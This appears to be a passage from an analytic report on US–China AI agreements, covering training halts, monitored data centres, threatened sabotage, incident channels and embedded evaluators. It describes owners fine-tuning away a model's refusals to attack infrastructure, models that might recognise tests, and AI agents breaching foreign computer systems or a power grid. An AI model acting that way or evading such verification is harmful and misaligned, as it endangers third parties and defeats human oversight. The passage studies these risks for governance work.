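Patell and Guest consider a guarantee that passes from one generation to the next. A model would help to build a successor only if the successor carried the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. They expect this to be even harder than making a single model refuse reliably. Failures would also accumulate, so if each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, it would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. If it did survive, it would be even harder to correct than a lock on one model.

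Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether a treaty could require agents that work on government AI research to make sure all later models comply. To enforce this, the agents might need so much access to networks and authority over the research that most states would refuse. Agents with that much power would also be dangerous if they were misaligned.

Neither version stops an owner from building the successor without the locked model's help, using its own engineers and older software. Patell and Guest suggest, very tentatively, that an automatic penalty could also apply to an owner caught developing systems without the agreed constraints. The penalty would work only if the development were detected, but pretraining a new model is much easier to detect than realigning an old one. The owner could declare a pretraining run in advance and agree not to use the new model until the rival had examined it.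 The rival would then have to check all five claims again for a more capable model that might be better at recognising tests.

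## Agreements that do not depend on knowing a model's goals

Rivals that can't verify the goals of each other's models could still make agreements about things that are easier to see or count, such as chips, data centres and large training runs. They could also rely on threats, or settle for warning each other about accidents. These arrangements all depend on fewer of the five claims than a certificate for a particular model does.

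| Arrangement | What it restrains | Claims it still needs | Whether late realignment defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on training compute, or a halt | The creation of more capable models | Completeness, at least for large groups of chips | No, unless existing models are already dangerous enough |
| Rules for declared data centres | How owners use the chips that inspectors know about | Identity and completeness | Yes if the rule concerns which model runs, no if it concerns only the amount of computing |
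| Threatened sabotage | A dash for a decisive advantage | Completeness, established by spying | Not during pretraining, but afterwards there is little left to sabotage |
| Shared testing practice and incident warnings | Accidents | None | No, because neither side vouches for its models |

### A limit on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that might last decades. Like Cankaya, they work at MIRI. Their agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would ban training another model on that scale. Existing models could stay in use.

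Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need almost five years to reach the banned level. To reach it sooner, an owner would have to hide many more chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align very advanced AI. If they are right, no inspector could certify such a model as safe, and the safest course is not to build it. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. A government that finds this far-fetched could still support a halt, because its rivals would then have no AI project to attack.

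The halt does not prevent realignment. The fine-tuning in the earlier example, counted as a separate run, takes about 1/3,300 of the computation at which monitoring begins, and 16 chips would finish it in eight minutes. This matters little if existing models are too weak to threaten a rival's survival. But the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that by May 2026, people across industry and government saw Anthropic's Mythos model as having the capabilities of an unprecedented cyberweapon. Under a halt, the owner of a model like that would keep it and could train away its refusals.

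A fixed limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, because a few people can improve an algorithm with few chips and may not need to write much down.

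The plan concedes that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that the political will does not yet exist. It estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. To Beijing, a halt by both countries might look like an attempt to keep China in second place. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative involving limits "as being a trap".

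### How a halt would end

A halt on training postpones the question of a model's goals until someone proposes to lift the halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines what conditions should be met before the signatories raise the limit on training. A condition is accurate if it would be met only when the risks had fallen, and verifiable if there would be no room for argument about whether it had been met. Finke expects a trade-off between the two, because research progress is hard to measure unambiguously. A calendar date, for instance, is trivial to verify but has no connection with whether AI has become safe.

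The condition "alignment is solved" has the opposite problem. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until there is an established consensus that alignment methods work, and Finke considers letting a council of experts decide. The signatories might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and would then resent its power over them. Companies with money at stake would also try to meet whatever condition the treaty set, regardless of its purpose.

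The council could instead judge claimed solutions to narrower technical problems, as mathematicians judge claims to a prize. One candidate is AI with provable guarantees. Researchers would extract an algorithm from a model's weights and prove that it meets stated safety requirements. Each government could check the proof itself, which would largely resolve the trade-off, but nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model. The proof would also guarantee safety only to the extent that the requirements capture it.

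Even an undisputed solution to alignment might not reassure a rival, because a model that reliably does what its owner wants would also attack on command. The halt could then end just as AI weapons that reliably follow orders became practical. To prevent this, the exit condition would have to cover how owners use the solution, and inspectors would again need to verify all five claims.

A proof could help if chips refused to run any model without one. A retrained model would need a new proof, just as it would need a new signature under the two-key lock. The rival couldn't delay a harmless update to win a concession on trade, because the chips would check the proof automatically. The lock would still have to withstand tampering by the owner.

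None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from nuclear arms control to the protection of the ozone layer, includes a criterion for ending it entirely. They mainly set rules for a state that wants to leave early. Finke recommends that limits on AI development last for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would specify the conditions for resuming development. But developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend that period preparing to race.

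A signatory could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so signatories would have time to respond to an outsider building one. The notice period would give no useful warning of a realignment that takes two hours.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality of an exit condition, ahead of national sovereignty and verifiability. That ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI itself about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A government that mainly fears the other signatory would probably rank verifiability first.

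### Rules for declared data centres

The monitoring systems that Baker's team at RAND and Harack's Oxford-led group propose could be used to check compliance with many different rules. Two governments might agree, for example, that neither will use more than 50,000 chips for military research. Such a limit is attractive because an owner seems unlikely to gain a decisive advantage without running a model on a very large scale, whatever the model's goals are. A retrained model also counts toward the limit as much as any other.

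An inspector who counts chips cannot tell whether they are doing military work. To find out, the inspector has to read some of the work, which brings back the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A cap on all AI chips would avoid this problem but would restrict hospitals and search engines along with the army. A list of approved models would again require proof that the model running is the approved one, and inspectors would have to find a few requests to an altered model among billions of ordinary ones.

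The technology isn't ready either. Even if it were, a model could plan one attack on a power grid while staying under any cap a government could accept.

### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of restraint that requires very little cooperation. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the paper's term for this, states hold back because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens the balance of power. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

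Threatening to sabotage a dangerous project has an advantage over everything described so far, because the rival doesn't have to believe the owner's promises or ask permission to inspect anything. The rival needs only enough intelligence to notice the project and some means of damaging it, which it won't have to use if the threat works.

Barnett and Scher worry that an arrangement based on threatened sabotage is stable only while states can see into one another's projects and interfere with them. States can probably do both today, when frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. The leading projects would also need security that keeps models away from terrorists but still lets foreign governments watch progress and break in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threatened sabotage and low under a coordinated halt.

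A rival that can't tell a harmless model from a hostile one has to base its threat on a project's capability, so an owner with peaceful intentions can't earn an exemption. The rival also has to act before training ends. Once the weights exist, someone can copy them to a drive, and destroying the data centre would only limit how widely the owner could use them.

Late realignment weakens a rival's threat to sabotage training. Suppose a rival tolerates a new model because the model refuses to attack foreign infrastructure. If the owner then removes the refusals in an afternoon, the rival has no large training run left to sabotage. It could still threaten the chips needed to run the model at scale, but it would first have to discover that the model had changed.

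### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have so far chosen the least demanding option, which is to talk, compare testing methods and warn each other of accidents. At the first such talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, participants told the Los Angeles Times. The two countries nevertheless agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits that agreement to years of quiet meetings between unofficial experts.

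In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts. The American text gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI is short for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has the same wording but uses "AI".

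**Neither passage provides for either country to check the other's models.** Nor does anything that officials reportedly announced at or after the November meetings.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, came closest to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

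Sharing test methods needs none of the five claims, because each government tests its own models and draws its own conclusions. It could still prevent accidents. If American engineers share a way to find the phrase that makes a model ignore its operators, Chinese engineers can look for the same fault, and both countries are safer. But a rival gets no evidence that the other side ran the tests, reported the results honestly or kept the model that passed. The two sides may also disagree about whose practices to share. In May, Bessent said he wanted to roll out "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He doubted that the talks would happen if China were ahead.

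Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the incident channel can function, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. One likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

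A prompt warning could stop a government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, provided it believes the warning. Suppose an American agent shuts down a Chinese power grid and Washington calls to say that nobody ordered it. Beijing would have no way to tell whether this was true, since the owner could have retrained the model for an attack the day before. Beijing would again have to judge what the model was meant to do, but with much less time. Warnings would probably help most with small incidents, where a false explanation would gain the caller little.

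Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for stronger coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two had agreed to set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Before the September summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

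Bessent said Trump and Xi had reached an understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

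A rule that a person must approve any attack by an AI covers how an army uses a model, so it doesn't depend on the model's goals. It would reduce the danger of a war that no person chose to start, but it wouldn't stop a general from ordering an AI to attack a foreign power grid. An outsider would also struggle to check compliance, since software that waits for a person's approval can look almost the same as software that doesn't, and the owner can switch between them as easily as missile crews could restore old targets.

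### Chinese and American positions

Xi told Trump in September that the two countries have "the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the two countries' AI dialogue an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and said Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

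None of these statements mentions inspection. Chinese officials talk about human control and fairness between states, while American officials mostly talk about staying ahead. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Each side could easily see a proposal for inspections as another attempt by its rival to gain an advantage.

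Unofficial discussions have been a little more encouraging. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, told KPBS that she took part in several "very substantive" ones about AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer, and that the two countries have a lot of common ground. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. According to VOA, he said September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

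### Evaluators inside the companies

Pressure to slow down has also come from the AI industry, where employees wrote a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to pace development. Barnett and Scher had earlier argued for a similar "Off Switch", made up of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. People could still agree to build these means even if they disagree about whether to halt.

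In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies first, and then coordinating within the industry and between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

An evaluator who works inside a company every day could help verify the stability claim, which visiting inspectors find hardest to check. With enough access, the evaluator might see the fine-tuning jobs, learn why engineers ran them and notice when a new version replaced the approved one. The evaluator might therefore easily notice a realignment that can't be detected from outside the company.

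That would be useful to the American public, but Beijing would probably not find it convincing. An evaluator who enters with the company's permission and is subject to American law would be under pressure to stay silent about a classified project. The American government might also run its own copy of the model at a site the evaluator never enters. Any reassuring report would come from people Beijing considers part of the American side.

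The rival might give more weight to an evaluator's criticism than to praise, since an evaluator who often embarrasses the company is less likely to be a front for it. It would also trust an evaluator it chose itself, or one from a neutral country, more than an American one. But the owner would have the same reasons to keep that evaluator away from the weights as it would any foreign inspector.

As a compromise, the home evaluator could sign a fingerprint of every version the company deploys and deposit the list in a neutral country. The rival would learn almost nothing from the list at first. But if inspectors later gained access to the machines, they could compare the versions they found with years of signed entries, and any version missing from the list would be hard to explain.
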